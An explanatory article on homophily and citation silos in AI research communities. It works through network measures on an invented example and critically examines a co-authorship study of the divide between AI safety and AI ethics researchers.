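# Homophily and Citation Silos in AI Research Communities

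## What homophily and citation silos are

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) belong to communities, such as natural language processing or AI ethics, that have their own conferences and reading habits. Members of a community mostly write papers with each other, and those papers mostly cite work from the same community. Homophily is the tendency of members of a group to form links with one another more often than with outsiders. A citation silo is a group of papers that cite one another far more, and other relevant work far less, than would be expected by chance. Studies of homophily in research usually examine co-authorship, while silos concern citations. The two are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other.

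### Homophily

*Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) traces the word "homophily" to a 1954 essay by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton. They wanted to know whether people befriend those who resemble them in status (race, education, occupation) or in values. Their data came from a survey of a mixed-race housing project in Pittsburgh. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) revisits the archive.

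The essay sorted the project's white residents by their views on racial integration: 34% counted as liberal, 45% as ambivalent and 21% as illiberal. If views had played no part in friendship, about 34% of the liberals' close friends would have been liberals, but the actual share was 45%. Among illiberals, the share was 24%, barely above the expected 21%. Most friendships in the survey were still between people in different groups, so "more often" in the definition has to mean more often than the mix of available people would produce, not necessarily most of the time. The evidence was also thinner than the term's later use might suggest, since Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the black residents, about half the project, because too few of them held illiberal or ambivalent views to allow a comparison.

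*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of decades of homophily studies, distinguishes baseline homophily, which follows from the sizes of the groups, from inbreeding homophily, which is whatever remains beyond that. If a workshop of 90 machine learning researchers and 10 philosophers drew co-authors by lottery, about 90% of the machine learning researchers' co-authors would come from machine learning, and all of that would be baseline homophily. About 10% of the philosophers' co-authors would be philosophers. If the actual share were 50%, the gap between 10% and 50% would be inbreeding homophily, which is large even though half of the philosophers' co-authors would still be outsiders.

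An in-group share is the plain fraction of links that join two members of the same group, and it combines the two parts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports an in-group share of 83.1% for authors in those two fields. Judging how high that is requires a comparison with randomised versions of the same network.

McPherson and colleagues use "inbreeding" for any homophily beyond what group sizes alone would produce. The word suggests choice, but it covers the organisations that bring people together and any other trait that correlates with the one under study, as well as personal preference. Two researchers may never write a paper together because they disagree about what matters, because they work in different departments, or because one trained in law and the other in statistics. A co-authorship network looks the same in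 all these cases. Merton, Marie Jahoda and Patricia Salter had already treated homophily as a product of social and cultural forces, appearing under some conditions and not others, in an unpublished 1949 manuscript that Kurgan and colleagues found in Merton's papers.

Homophily matters for research because it affects how information spreads. McPherson and colleagues argue that whatever travels through personal contacts tends to stay among similar people, because greater social distance means greater network distance, the number of relationships a piece of news has to pass through. This applies less clearly to published papers, which a stranger can read and cite without knowing anyone involved.

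### Two kinds of network

A network consists of nodes, such as people, organisations or documents, and the links between them. Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013) describe the two networks relevant here in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*. In a co-authorship network, the nodes are authors, and a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. These links have no direction because co-authorship is mutual. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an arrow runs from each paper to every paper it cites, which is almost always older.

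Groups that never write papers together may still cite each other often. Suppose ten researchers in Lyon and ten in Osaka all work on software that summarises medical records. Nobody in Lyon has ever written a paper with anybody in Osaka, so the co-authorship network splits into two separate pieces and its in-group share is 100%. But six of every ten references in a Lyon paper are to Osaka papers, and Osaka papers cite Lyon papers at the same rate, so the in-group share of citations is 40%. Co-authorship data alone would not show that each team builds on the other's work.

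In the reverse case, Lyon works on medical records and Osaka on medical scans, and a joint grant requires every paper to have one author from each city. Every link in the co-authorship network now crosses between the cities, so the in-group share is zero. The papers on records, however, cite only papers on records, and the papers on scans cite only papers on scans. The two literatures are silos if the scan papers contain results that would have helped with records. Otherwise the separation is harmless, which is why the definition of a silo includes the word "relevant". Relevance is a judgement about content, so counting citations cannot establish it.

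Real fields fall between these extremes. Martin and colleagues analysed nearly half a million physics papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2009. Around 20% of citations went to papers that shared an author with the citing paper, 75 to 80% went to people the citing authors had never written a paper with, and the small remainder went to former co-authors. The data leave out collaborations in other journals, so the true share for co-authors is somewhat higher. *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) describes an earlier finding, similar to the Lyon and Osaka case, that high-profile authors generally do not write papers together but do cite one another closely.

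Still, the co-authorship and citation networks are related. In the physics data, when one author cited another, the second later cited the first in 43.8% of cases if the two had written together before, and in 13.5% if they had not. Citations to a former co-author's paper also came sooner, on average about seven years after publication, compared with nine for a stranger's. Martin and colleagues interpret the reciprocity figure cautiously, because former co-authors usually work on the same subject and would cite each other anyway. *A small world of citations?* (Wallace, Larivière and Gingras, 2011) compared specialties across the natural and social sciences and found that the propensity to cite co-authors, and co-authors of co-authors, varied widely. It adds that a large group whose members use each other's work need not be a "citation cartel". So there is no known rate for converting a result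 about co-authorship in AI into one about citation.

### What a citation means, and what its absence means

Citation counts treat every citation alike, but authors cite for different reasons. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, describe two old theories. Merton's normative theory holds that scientists cite to give credit where they owe it. Social constructivists hold that scientists also cite to persuade, by surrounding a claim with respectable support. The studies they review also include a motive that Erikson and Erlandson call social alignment, in which an author cites certain works to show which tradition the paper belongs to. That motive matters for silos in particular, since authors might cite their own community partly to show that they belong to it.

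Some citations are criticism, so a community that cites another heavily may be disagreeing with it. Estimates of how many citations are critical vary widely. In one study covered by the same review, 3.4% of 496 passages citing a single management paper were critical. An automated study of 345 passages in engineering papers put the share at 30%, but its classifier was right only 60% of the time when it labelled a passage as criticism.

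Many cited works have little influence on the papers that cite them. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors from across the sciences how much 17,154 references in their own papers had influenced their research choices. They rated the influence of 54% of the references as "minor" or "very minor", where "very minor" meant that the paper would have been much the same without the reference. Studies that classify citations from the text find even fewer influential ones. Tahamtan and Bornmann report three in which under 15% of citations counted as influential, but two of these give identical counts for 465 labelled citations from the main archive of language-processing papers, so those two seem to be a single finding.

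Citations to other fields may tend to have less influence on the citing paper. In a study of 32 papers from the *Journal of Informetrics*, which Tahamtan and Bornmann also cover, the introductions contained 154 citations to other disciplines and 125 to the home discipline, while the methods sections contained 24 and 62. This suggests that the papers drew on other disciplines more for context than for technique. The sample is small and comes from one journal, but the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues points the same way. It found that the most influential references tended to be those that researchers had discovered early in a project. Early discoveries came more often through colleagues and talks, and late ones more often through database searches. If that holds in AI, researchers with few personal contacts in another community will tend to find its papers late, when the study's design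 is already fixed. The survey did not test whether this happens between communities.

A missing citation is at least as ambiguous. The authors may not have known the work, may have known it and thought it irrelevant, or may have used it without saying so. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, read biogeography articles for signs of what had influenced them and found that most of the influence went uncited. Sometimes an idea becomes so much a part of accepted knowledge that people stop citing its source, which Merton (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, calls "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few papers that use gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, cite Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who described it in 1847.

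In *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain tried to measure the effect for "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from evolutionary biology that goes back to John Maynard Smith. Counted by article, obliteration peaked at 62% in 2002 and was 53% in 2008. A stricter count, which included only articles that attached no citation at all to the term, gave lower percentages with no clear pattern, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the counting rule. Obliteration complicates the study of silos because an idea can cross from one community to another, become common knowledge there, and leave hardly a trace in the citation network.

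### The communities

Machine learning is the study of methods by which computers learn from data. It is the broadest of the communities here, and its main conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Natural language processing (NLP) studies systems that handle human language. It grew partly out of linguistics and has its own conferences, including ACL and EMNLP. Computer vision studies systems that handle images and video, and its best-known conference is CVPR. The three communities share most of their tools, and large language models have made machine learning and NLP especially hard to tell apart.

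Interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained model arrives at its outputs, has less clear boundaries than the others. Roytburg and Miller place it among the methods of AI safety, where researchers use it to audit the inner mechanisms of models. They also note that AI ethics has a related programme called transparency, which aims to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect.

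AI safety is research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, including work to prevent catastrophes. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines far more capable than people could threaten human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned this concern into a technical agenda with five parts: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming their rewards, supervising systems whose work is hard to check, exploring safely, and handling conditions that differ from training. The field's priorities have also been shaped by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

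AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems. It grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and its conferences include FAccT and AIES. Faced with the same failure, AI safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see a system that reproduces the inequalities of the society that built it, and ask whose values the objective represented.

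### What divides safety from ethics

Roytburg and Miller name two arguments that keep the fields apart. The distraction argument comes from the ethics side. Its proponents argue that talent, funding and public attention are finite, and that spending them on speculative existential risks leaves less for addressing biased or abusive systems, which are hurting people now, especially marginalised groups. In their view, this delays justice until someone has dealt with a danger that may never come.

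The argument needs both of its premises. If the donors who fund safety research would never have funded fairness research, then safety has not taken money from fairness, though it may still have taken public attention. And a safety researcher who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely will accept the logic but disagree that the risk is "speculative". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, and neither side has a test that would settle it.

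Critics complain that engineers cannot carry out the recommendations of ethics research, because a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" does not specify a change to a model's architecture or training. The complaint has some force when the recommendations are addressed to engineers, but many are not. Ethics researchers often want regulation, institutional oversight or a say for affected people in the design, and a proposed law does not need to be expressible as a training objective. Part of the field is also already formal, such as the group fairness constraints that require a model's outcomes or error rates to match across demographic groups.

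It is unclear whether these arguments cause the separation. Roytburg and Miller suggest that they underlie it, but their study measures co-authorship and does not test motives, and they conclude that the barriers seem more social and institutional than intellectual. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that safety and ethics are overlapping communities and that the choice between them is a false binary. If they are right, this is a problem for any measurement that begins by assigning each author to one side.

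## How separation is measured against chance

Researchers measure homophily or a citation silo by comparing the actual links with a baseline, an estimate of where the links would go if group membership made no difference. They use several baselines, which can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

Take an invented literature of 1,000 papers. Group A has 800 of them and group B has 200, and together they make 10,000 citations.

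| | To A | To B | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (800 papers) | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| From B (200 papers) | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total received | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

### Raw shares

The in-group share needs no baseline:

in-group share = links within groups / all links

Here it is (8,100 + 600) / 10,000, or 87%. The E-I index (for "external" and "internal") expresses the same thing on a different scale:

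E-I index = (links between groups − links within groups) / all links

This gives (1,300 − 8,700) / 10,000 = −0.74. The index runs from −1, when every link stays inside a group, to +1, when every link crosses between groups. It equals one minus twice the in-group share, so it adds no information beyond that share.

Both numbers include baseline homophily, so they depend heavily on group size. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) calculate in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* that random links give an expected in-group share of 50% when two groups are equal in size and 96% when they split 98:2.

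The share can also be calculated for each group. Group A gives 90% of its citations to itself and group B gives 60%, so A is more inward-looking on the raw figures.

### Observed and expected citations

The observed-to-expected ratio compares each of those shares with what chance would produce:

ratio from one group to another = share of its citations that go there / share expected if targets were random

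Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) call this ratio "propensity" in *How Does Research Evolve?*. Their baseline is a uniform draw, in which every paper is equally likely to be cited. Since A has 80% of the papers, 80% of anyone's citations should go to A and 20% to B. A's ratio for citing itself is then 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, and B's is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. A has the higher raw share but is barely above chance, while B cites itself three times as often as chance would predict.

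B is more insular than A by the ratio, but the two are equally insular after correcting for the ratio's ceiling, which is lower for larger groups. If A cited only itself, its ratio would be 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, whereas B's could reach 5. Dividing each group's excess over chance by its largest possible excess corrects for this. A is 10 percentage points above chance out of a possible 20, and B is 40 points above out of a possible 80, so both score one half. Citations between the groups also show equal insularity, since each group cites the other at 0.5 times the chance rate.

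A ratio of 3 can also come from popularity. Suppose A, like B, gave 60% of its citations to B. B's ratio for citing itself would still be 3, but B would hardly be a silo, since everybody would cite B at the same rate. A uniform draw cannot distinguish a silo from a popular community because it doesn't account for how often the rest of the literature cites B.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline that cuts each citation into two "half-links", one leaving the citing paper and one arriving at the cited paper, and then pairs the halves at random. Every subfield still makes and receives as many citations as before. However, the paper's printed formula doesn't match this description. It calculates the expected number of citations from one subfield to another by multiplying the first subfield's share of papers, the second's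 share of papers and the total number of citations.

| Citations | Uniform draw | Half-links | Paper counts on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| A to B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| B to A | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| B to B | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

B's papers make 5 citations each, while A's make 11.25. The paper-count formula doesn't adjust for this difference. It gives B 2,000 expected citations, twice as many as B makes, so both of B's ratios are half what they are under the uniform draw. A field with short reference lists will therefore have lower ratios both for citing itself and for citing other fields. Ratios from two studies are comparable only if both studies calculated expected citations the same way.

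### Assortativity and modularity

Ratios come one per pair of groups. To describe a whole network with a single number, researchers often use the assortativity coefficient, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined. ("Assortative mixing" is another name for homophily, as *The structure and function of complex networks* notes.) Call the in-group share S, and call the in-group share expected under the half-link baseline X. To get X, multiply the share of all citations that a group makes by the share that it receives, and add up the results for all groups. For A this is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and for B it is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so X is 0.78. Then:

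modularity = S − X = 0.87 − 0.78 = 0.09

assortativity = (S − X) / (1 − X) = 0.09 / 0.22 = 0.41

Modularity is the excess over chance, and assortativity is that excess as a fraction of the largest excess possible. *Interior–Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) gives this relation for directed networks in general. Dividing by the maximum helps when comparing networks, because the maximum varies. With these totals modularity could not exceed 0.22, but between two groups that each made and received half the citations it could reach 0.5. A modularity of 0.09 would be about two-fifths of the maximum in the first case and less than one-fifth in the second.

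An assortativity of 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. Newman found 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.586 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference. If every link crosses between groups, the coefficient is −1 for two groups with equal numbers of links, but −0.5 for three such groups. Newman defends this difference, arguing that random mixing among many groups already pairs mostly unlike members, so a network with no in-group links is not far from random. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider it a defect, because two networks with no in-group links should get the same score.

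Newman also shows how to estimate the statistical error by removing one link at a time, recalculating the coefficient, and summing the squared changes to get the variance. This method treats links as independent measurements, but citations are not independent, because all the references in a paper reflect one team's reading. The true uncertainty for a citation network is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

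A more serious problem is that assortativity can fall when one group is small, even if the tendency to link within groups stays the same. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, generated artificial networks with that tendency fixed at 0.8 and varied only the size of the minority. Assortativity fell from 0.6 to nearly 0 as the minority shrank. This can produce a false trend in real data. Among computer scientists, assortativity by gender in co-authorship rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010, while the minority's share of authors grew from 11% to 21%. After Karimi and Oliveira corrected for group size, the coefficient hardly changed (0.16 in 1980 and 0.14 in 2010). AI safety and AI ethics have both grown quickly, so a rising coefficient for either would need the same check.

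Their correction divides each cell of the table by the two groups' shares of the population before calculating the coefficient. In the invented literature, it raises assortativity from 0.41 to 0.55.

A single coefficient can hide differences between two groups' preferences, even after correcting for group size. Karimi and Oliveira show that assortativity is exactly zero when a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority prefers the minority to an equal degree. The two tendencies cancel, giving the same coefficient as a network in which nobody has any preference. If a small field ignores a large one that cites it heavily, only separate ratios for each field will show this.

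Mironov and Prokhorenkova list properties that a good measure of homophily should have. For example, it should rise when someone adds an in-group link, give the same value for all random networks, and give the same value for all completely separated ones. They construct a measure with all the listed properties for undirected networks, such as co-authorship, but prove that no measure can have them all for directed networks, such as citations, because the requirements contradict each other. The choice of measure can change which network appears more homophilic. When they compared 1,000 pairs of molecular networks, the in-group share and the assortativity coefficient agreed in only 73% of cases.

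### Comparing a field with other fields

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examines how widely NLP draws on 23 other fields, from computer science to sociology. One of its measures is the percentage of a field's citations that go to work in the same field, which is the in-group share for one group. The paper also introduces two new measures.

Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence (ORCP) compares a field's citing habits with those of other fields:

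ORCP of a field toward a target = share of its citations that go to the target − average share that all fields give the target

The baseline is how other fields cite, and it doesn't directly account for the number of papers available. NLP cites psychology more than it cites most fields outside computing, but its ORCP toward psychology is −5 percentage points because other fields cite psychology even more on average. That average weights every field equally, so a tiny field counts as much as medicine. Because the measure is relative, it would miss a change that affected all fields equally. If the share of citations going to psychology fell by five percentage points in every field, no field's ORCP toward psychology would change.

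In the invented literature, A gives 90% of its citations to itself and B gives 40% of its citations to A, so the average share going to A is 65%. A's ORCP toward itself is the difference between 90% and that average, which is 25 percentage points. B's is also 25 points, because B gives itself 60% of its citations and the average share going to B is 35%. With only two groups, these numbers are always equal, so ORCP is informative only when there are three or more.

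The Citation Field Diversity Index (CFDI) describes how widely a field spreads its citations:

CFDI = 1 − the sum of the squared shares going to each field

The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two citations drawn at random from a field's references go to different fields. It is 0 if all citations go to one field, and its maximum is 0.5 for two fields and about 0.96 for 23. Field A, which splits its citations 90/10 between two fields, scores 1 − (0.90² + 0.10²) = 0.18. Field B, which splits them 60/40, scores 1 − (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.48, so B looks far more open.

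But CFDI does not correct for group size, so a small group can raise its score by citing itself more often than chance would predict. If B chose its citations uniformly at random, 80% would go to A and its CFDI would be 0.32. B cites itself three times as often as that, which raises its score to 0.48. When A favours itself, its score falls from the same 0.32 to 0.18. CFDI also does not take into account which field receives the citations. A field that cited only medicine would score 0, as would a field that cited only itself. A fall in CFDI therefore shows that a field's citations have become more concentrated, but the in-group share is needed to show whether they are concentrated on the field itself.

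### Paths and bridge authors

The measures so far count links. In a co-authorship network, the distance between people who have no direct link can also matter. A path is a chain of people in which each has written a paper with the next. If Priya and Wen have never written together but both have written with Tomas, the shortest path between them has two steps.

Roytburg and Miller count steps, but they also use a weighted distance in which the length of a link is one divided by the number of papers the two people wrote together. Two people with four joint papers are 0.25 apart. A detour can therefore be shorter than a direct link. If Priya had written one paper with Wen and four with Tomas, and Tomas had written four with Wen, the route from Priya to Wen through Tomas would have length 0.5, while the direct link would have length 1.

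Roytburg and Miller measure separation by taking the average shortest path between safety and ethics authors and subtracting the mean of the averages within each field. These averages can mislead because they cover only pairs that some path connects. If the last person linking two clusters left the network, the pairs on either side would drop out of the calculation, and the average could even fall. Roytburg and Miller therefore also report the share of pairs that can reach each other within a given number of steps, which goes down when a connection disappears.

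Betweenness measures how much a network relies on one person to connect the others. Each pair of other people contributes the fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through that person, and betweenness is the sum of these fractions. If the sum includes only pairs with one member in each group, the authors who bridge the groups have high values.

Roytburg and Miller measure how much the connections between safety and ethics depend on a small set of people. They rank authors, take the top 1% (about 46 of the 4,564 in their network), and calculate what share of the shortest paths between the two fields runs through at least one of them. Ranking by betweenness makes a high share close to guaranteed, because it selects people who lie on many paths. Ranking by number of co-authors, as in their main results, avoids this, but people with many co-authors lie on a lot of shortest paths of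 every kind, including those within their own field. A large share is evidence about the divide between safety and ethics only if it is larger than the share in a comparable network without a divide.

### Two null models

Researchers compare the real network with a null model, a randomised version that keeps some of its features and scrambles others. Roytburg and Miller use two null models, with 1,000 randomised networks from each.

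Label shuffling tests whether a network is more separated than it would be if its members were divided at random into groups of the same sizes. The researcher keeps every link in place, randomly reassigns the existing group labels among the authors, and recalculates the measure. After many repetitions, the p-value is the fraction of shuffles that score at least as high as the real network. In the invented literature, shuffling the papers' labels gives an average in-group share of 0.80² + 0.20² = 68%, compared with 87% with the original labels.

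Rewiring keeps the labels and changes the links. The researcher picks two links at random, say Priya–Tomas and Wen–Olga, and exchanges partners to make Priya–Olga and Wen–Tomas, unless this would duplicate an existing link or join someone to themselves. After many exchanges, little of the original pattern is left, but everyone still has the same number of co-authors. This tests whether the number of links each person has is enough to explain the result, for example because one group contains the busiest authors. In a citation network, the exchange swaps the targets of two citations, so every paper still makes and receives the same number. In the invented literature, rewiring gives an average in-group share of about 78%.

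The real share is 19 points above the 68% expected by chance under one null model and 9 points above the 78% expected under the other. Both baselines have already appeared in another form. The 68% follows from the paper-count formula that Li and colleagues print, and the 78% is the half-link baseline behind the assortativity coefficient.

The null models test different explanations for why cross-group paths pass through the top 1% of authors. Label shuffling keeps the real network's hubs and clusters. If nearly as many cross-group paths run through the top 1% after shuffling as before, the concentration comes from the network as a whole and has little to do with the boundary between safety and ethics. Rewiring keeps the hubs' numbers of co-authors but breaks up the clusters. If the top 1%'s share of paths is well above its share in the rewired network, clustering of some kind funnels paths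 through those people, but the comparison doesn't show whether the clusters are safety and ethics.

Neither null model can distinguish a boundary between fields from a boundary between teams. If 100 teams of ten researchers never worked with outsiders, and each team tossed a coin to decide whether to study safety or ethics, the in-group share would be 100% because everyone in a team would have the same label. Both null models would give about 50%, so the result would be highly significant even though nobody chose a colleague because of their field. A stricter test would shuffle the labels of whole teams. The in-group share would then be 100% in every shuffle, and the apparent effect would disappear. The example is extreme because real researchers change teams, but AI papers often have many authors, and a single paper with ten authors produces 45 links.

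### Who belongs to which group

Every measure above requires each paper or author to be assigned to a group first, and different methods of assignment produce different fields. Muntakim and colleagues and Li and colleagues both define NLP by venue, but Muntakim and colleagues include 13,461 papers from eight venues since 2015, while Li and colleagues include 7,280 papers from three conferences since 2000. Wahle and colleagues use the whole ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, with about 77,000 papers. All three count a NeurIPS paper on language models as outside NLP, so a citation to it from an ACL paper counts as a citation between fields, even if their authors work together. Wahle and colleagues therefore treat their figure for how often NLP cites itself as a lower bound.

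For other fields, Wahle and colleagues rely on a classifier that reads titles and abstracts and is right 86% of the time. Random classification errors make groups look much less separated than they are. If a classifier mislabelled one paper in ten in the invented literature, independently of who cites whom, the in-group share would fall from 87% to about 74%, and assortativity from 0.41 to 0.18. Errors that are correlated with citations could instead make groups look more separated. For example, a fairness paper that uses safety vocabulary presumably cites safety work too. If the classifier mistook it for a safety paper because of that vocabulary, those cross-group citations would be counted as in-group.

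Papers and people that belong to both groups are the hardest to handle, because they often make the connections between the groups. Suppose 80 of A's papers make all 900 citations from A to B, cite nothing else, and receive no citations. These papers are arguably about both subjects, so a researcher could leave them in A, exclude them as mixed, or move them to B.

| Treatment of the 80 papers | In-group share | Assortativity |
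|---|---|---|
| Left in A | 87% | 0.41 |
| Excluded | 96% | 0.73 |
| Moved to B | 96% | 0.86 |

The papers cite the same works in all three rows. Wahle and colleagues instead let a paper belong to several fields, so one citation to it counts once for each field.

Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and scored each paper by the proportion of its matches that were safety terms. A paper that matched only one list is "pure", and any other is "mixed". Some terms could have gone on either list. For example, "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword. They labeled each author in the same way, based on the author's papers, and included only authors with at least two papers in the network. Mixed authors make up 18% of all authors in the data, but 51% of those in the network.

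Part of that jump occurs because a single mixed paper is enough to make an author mixed, and people who write more papers have more chances to write one. About 9.5% of the papers are mixed. If these were distributed among authors at random, 63% of authors with ten papers would have at least one. Prolific authors will therefore tend to look like bridges between the fields whether or not they are especially interested in connecting them.

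The labelling rule also affects the in-group share of 83.1%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together within the data, because that paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every link between the two sides must therefore involve a mixed author, so the share depends on how mixed authors are classified, and the paper's methods section gives no rule for this. The separate in-group shares for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) are consistent with the overall figure if every author in the count is on one side or the other, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned the mixed authors to a side.

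Some researchers avoid labels by having a computer search for the division of the network with the highest modularity. This finds groups from the links alone, but the resulting modularity cannot serve as evidence that the groups are separate, because the search chose them to maximize it. Even a random network has some division with a modularity above zero.

### Which papers count

The choice of venues can bias a comparison before any papers are labelled. Roytburg and Miller drew on twelve venues. Two of these, FAccT and AIES, are devoted largely to ethics and supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML, the nearest equivalent for safety, supplied 112. Most of the safety papers therefore come from general conferences, where safety researchers work alongside everyone else, while a good part of the ethics papers come from conferences where ethics researchers mainly meet each other.

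Muntakim and colleagues' ratios also rest on incomplete data. They have 32,559 papers but found reference lists for only 21,633, and they count a citation only if the cited paper is also in their collection. Among papers with at least one such citation, the median number is four. The ratios therefore describe how papers at a set of major conferences cite one another, and exclude citations to journals, books and most preprints.

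Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They argue that unreviewed work may not represent the community, that many preprints later appear at conferences and would count twice, and that finding all the relevant ones would require following links from known papers, which would bias a study of links. These reasons are reasonable, but the exclusion probably affects safety more than ethics. Companies publish much safety research as technical reports, and much of the field's discussion takes place on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where researchers post arguments and results. Many posts have a single author and would add no co-authorship links. They would affect citations more, but they usually refer to other work by hyperlink, which the standard citation databases do not record.

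Including forum posts could move the results in either direction, depending on the measure. Suppose B in the invented literature also had 200 forum posts containing 1,000 references, all to B's own work. B's raw in-group share would rise from 60% to 80%, and the assortativity of the whole network would rise from 0.41 to 0.64. But B would have a third of all the documents, so its observed-to-expected ratio for citing itself would fall from 3 to 2.4.

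## Co-authorship evidence: AI safety, AI ethics and the authors who connect them

The main measurement of how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work is a co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller. They released it in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. This is well above chance, although part of the excess probably comes from the way they labelled authors. Their other main claim, that the two fields depend on a handful of people to connect them, has much weaker support.

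### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers that their twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025, excluding the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet available. Just over half came from NLP conferences. A search for their safety and ethics keywords cut the total to about 11,800. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. The remaining 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors.

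They tested the keyword search on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 papers about neither. It found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model. The success rates are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The false-positive rates are also hard to reconcile with the full search. The unrelated papers in the test came from NeurIPS, yet only 13% of all NeurIPS papers passed the full search. Perhaps the search they tested was looser than the one they used.

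The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with it on 109 and 113 of them. They agreed with each other on 111. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but kappa is supposed to correct for agreement by chance, and 0.925 is simply 111 divided by 120. The model seems to be good at deciding which papers belong in the study. It also categorized each paper as safety or ethics, but Roytburg and Miller took their labels from the keyword counts instead. Repeating the analysis with the model's categories would be an easy way to check how much the results depend on the keywords.

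The keywords define both fields broadly. The safety list includes "out-of-distribution", "human feedback" and even "testing", so a paper can count as safety research without any connection to catastrophic risk. The ethics list includes "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright". Roytburg and Miller therefore measured something closer to a divide between technical work on reliability and work on social harms, although they present it as one between people who worry about existential risk and people who worry about present harms.

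The divide between safety and ethics may also partly reflect one between machine learning and NLP. A third of the 6,442 papers come from NLP conferences, where hate speech and social bias are established topics. If NLP researchers mostly write papers with each other, as members of any discipline do, and lean towards ethics topics, then safety and ethics would look separate even if nobody chose co-authors on that basis. The study's null models do not control for this, because they shuffle labels and links across all twelve conferences. Shuffling the labels only within each conference would be a better test.

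The author network leaves out everyone with only one paper in the data, which removes 78% of the authors and leaves 4,564. Roytburg and Miller explain that the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse, and that the results would partly reflect how many one-paper authors each field had. They acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for newcomers. They also combine all six years into one network, so it cannot show whether the fields were moving apart or closer together, although the paper calls the schism "growing".

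### What the 83.1% means

The in-group share is 83.1% for the whole author network, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall share is higher than either group's because each link between the groups counts once in the overall figure but counts against both groups in the separate ones.

The shares are enough to calculate the number of links of each kind per 1,000. The same calculation works for a second network in the study, in which nodes are papers and links join papers that share an author.

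| Per 1,000 links | Author network | Paper network |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to safety | 469 | 250 |
| Ethics to ethics | 362 | 462 |
| Safety to ethics | 169 | 288 |
| In-group share, overall | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| In-group share, safety | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| In-group share, ethics | 68.2% | 61.6% |

Of every 1,000 links in the author network, 831 join two authors from the same group, 469 of them in safety and 362 in ethics. The other 169 join a safety author to an ethics author. Links within the group therefore make up 73.5% of the 638 links that involve a safety author and 68.2% of the 531 that involve an ethics author.

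The make-up of a typical researcher's list of co-authors differs from these group figures, because a link between two safety authors adds a safety name to two safety authors' lists, while a cross-group link adds an ethics name to only one. Across all safety authors' lists, 85% of the names are other safety authors. For ethics authors, the figure is 81%.

Roytburg and Miller do not give an assortativity coefficient, but it follows from the same counts. Every link has two ends, so 1,000 links have 2,000 ends. Safety authors account for 2 × 469 + 169 = 1,107 of them, or 55.35%, and ethics authors for the other 44.65%. If the ends paired up at random, the expected in-group share would be 0.5535² + 0.4465² = 50.6%. Then:

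assortativity = (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66

In the paper network the expected share is 52.2%, and the coefficient is 0.40.

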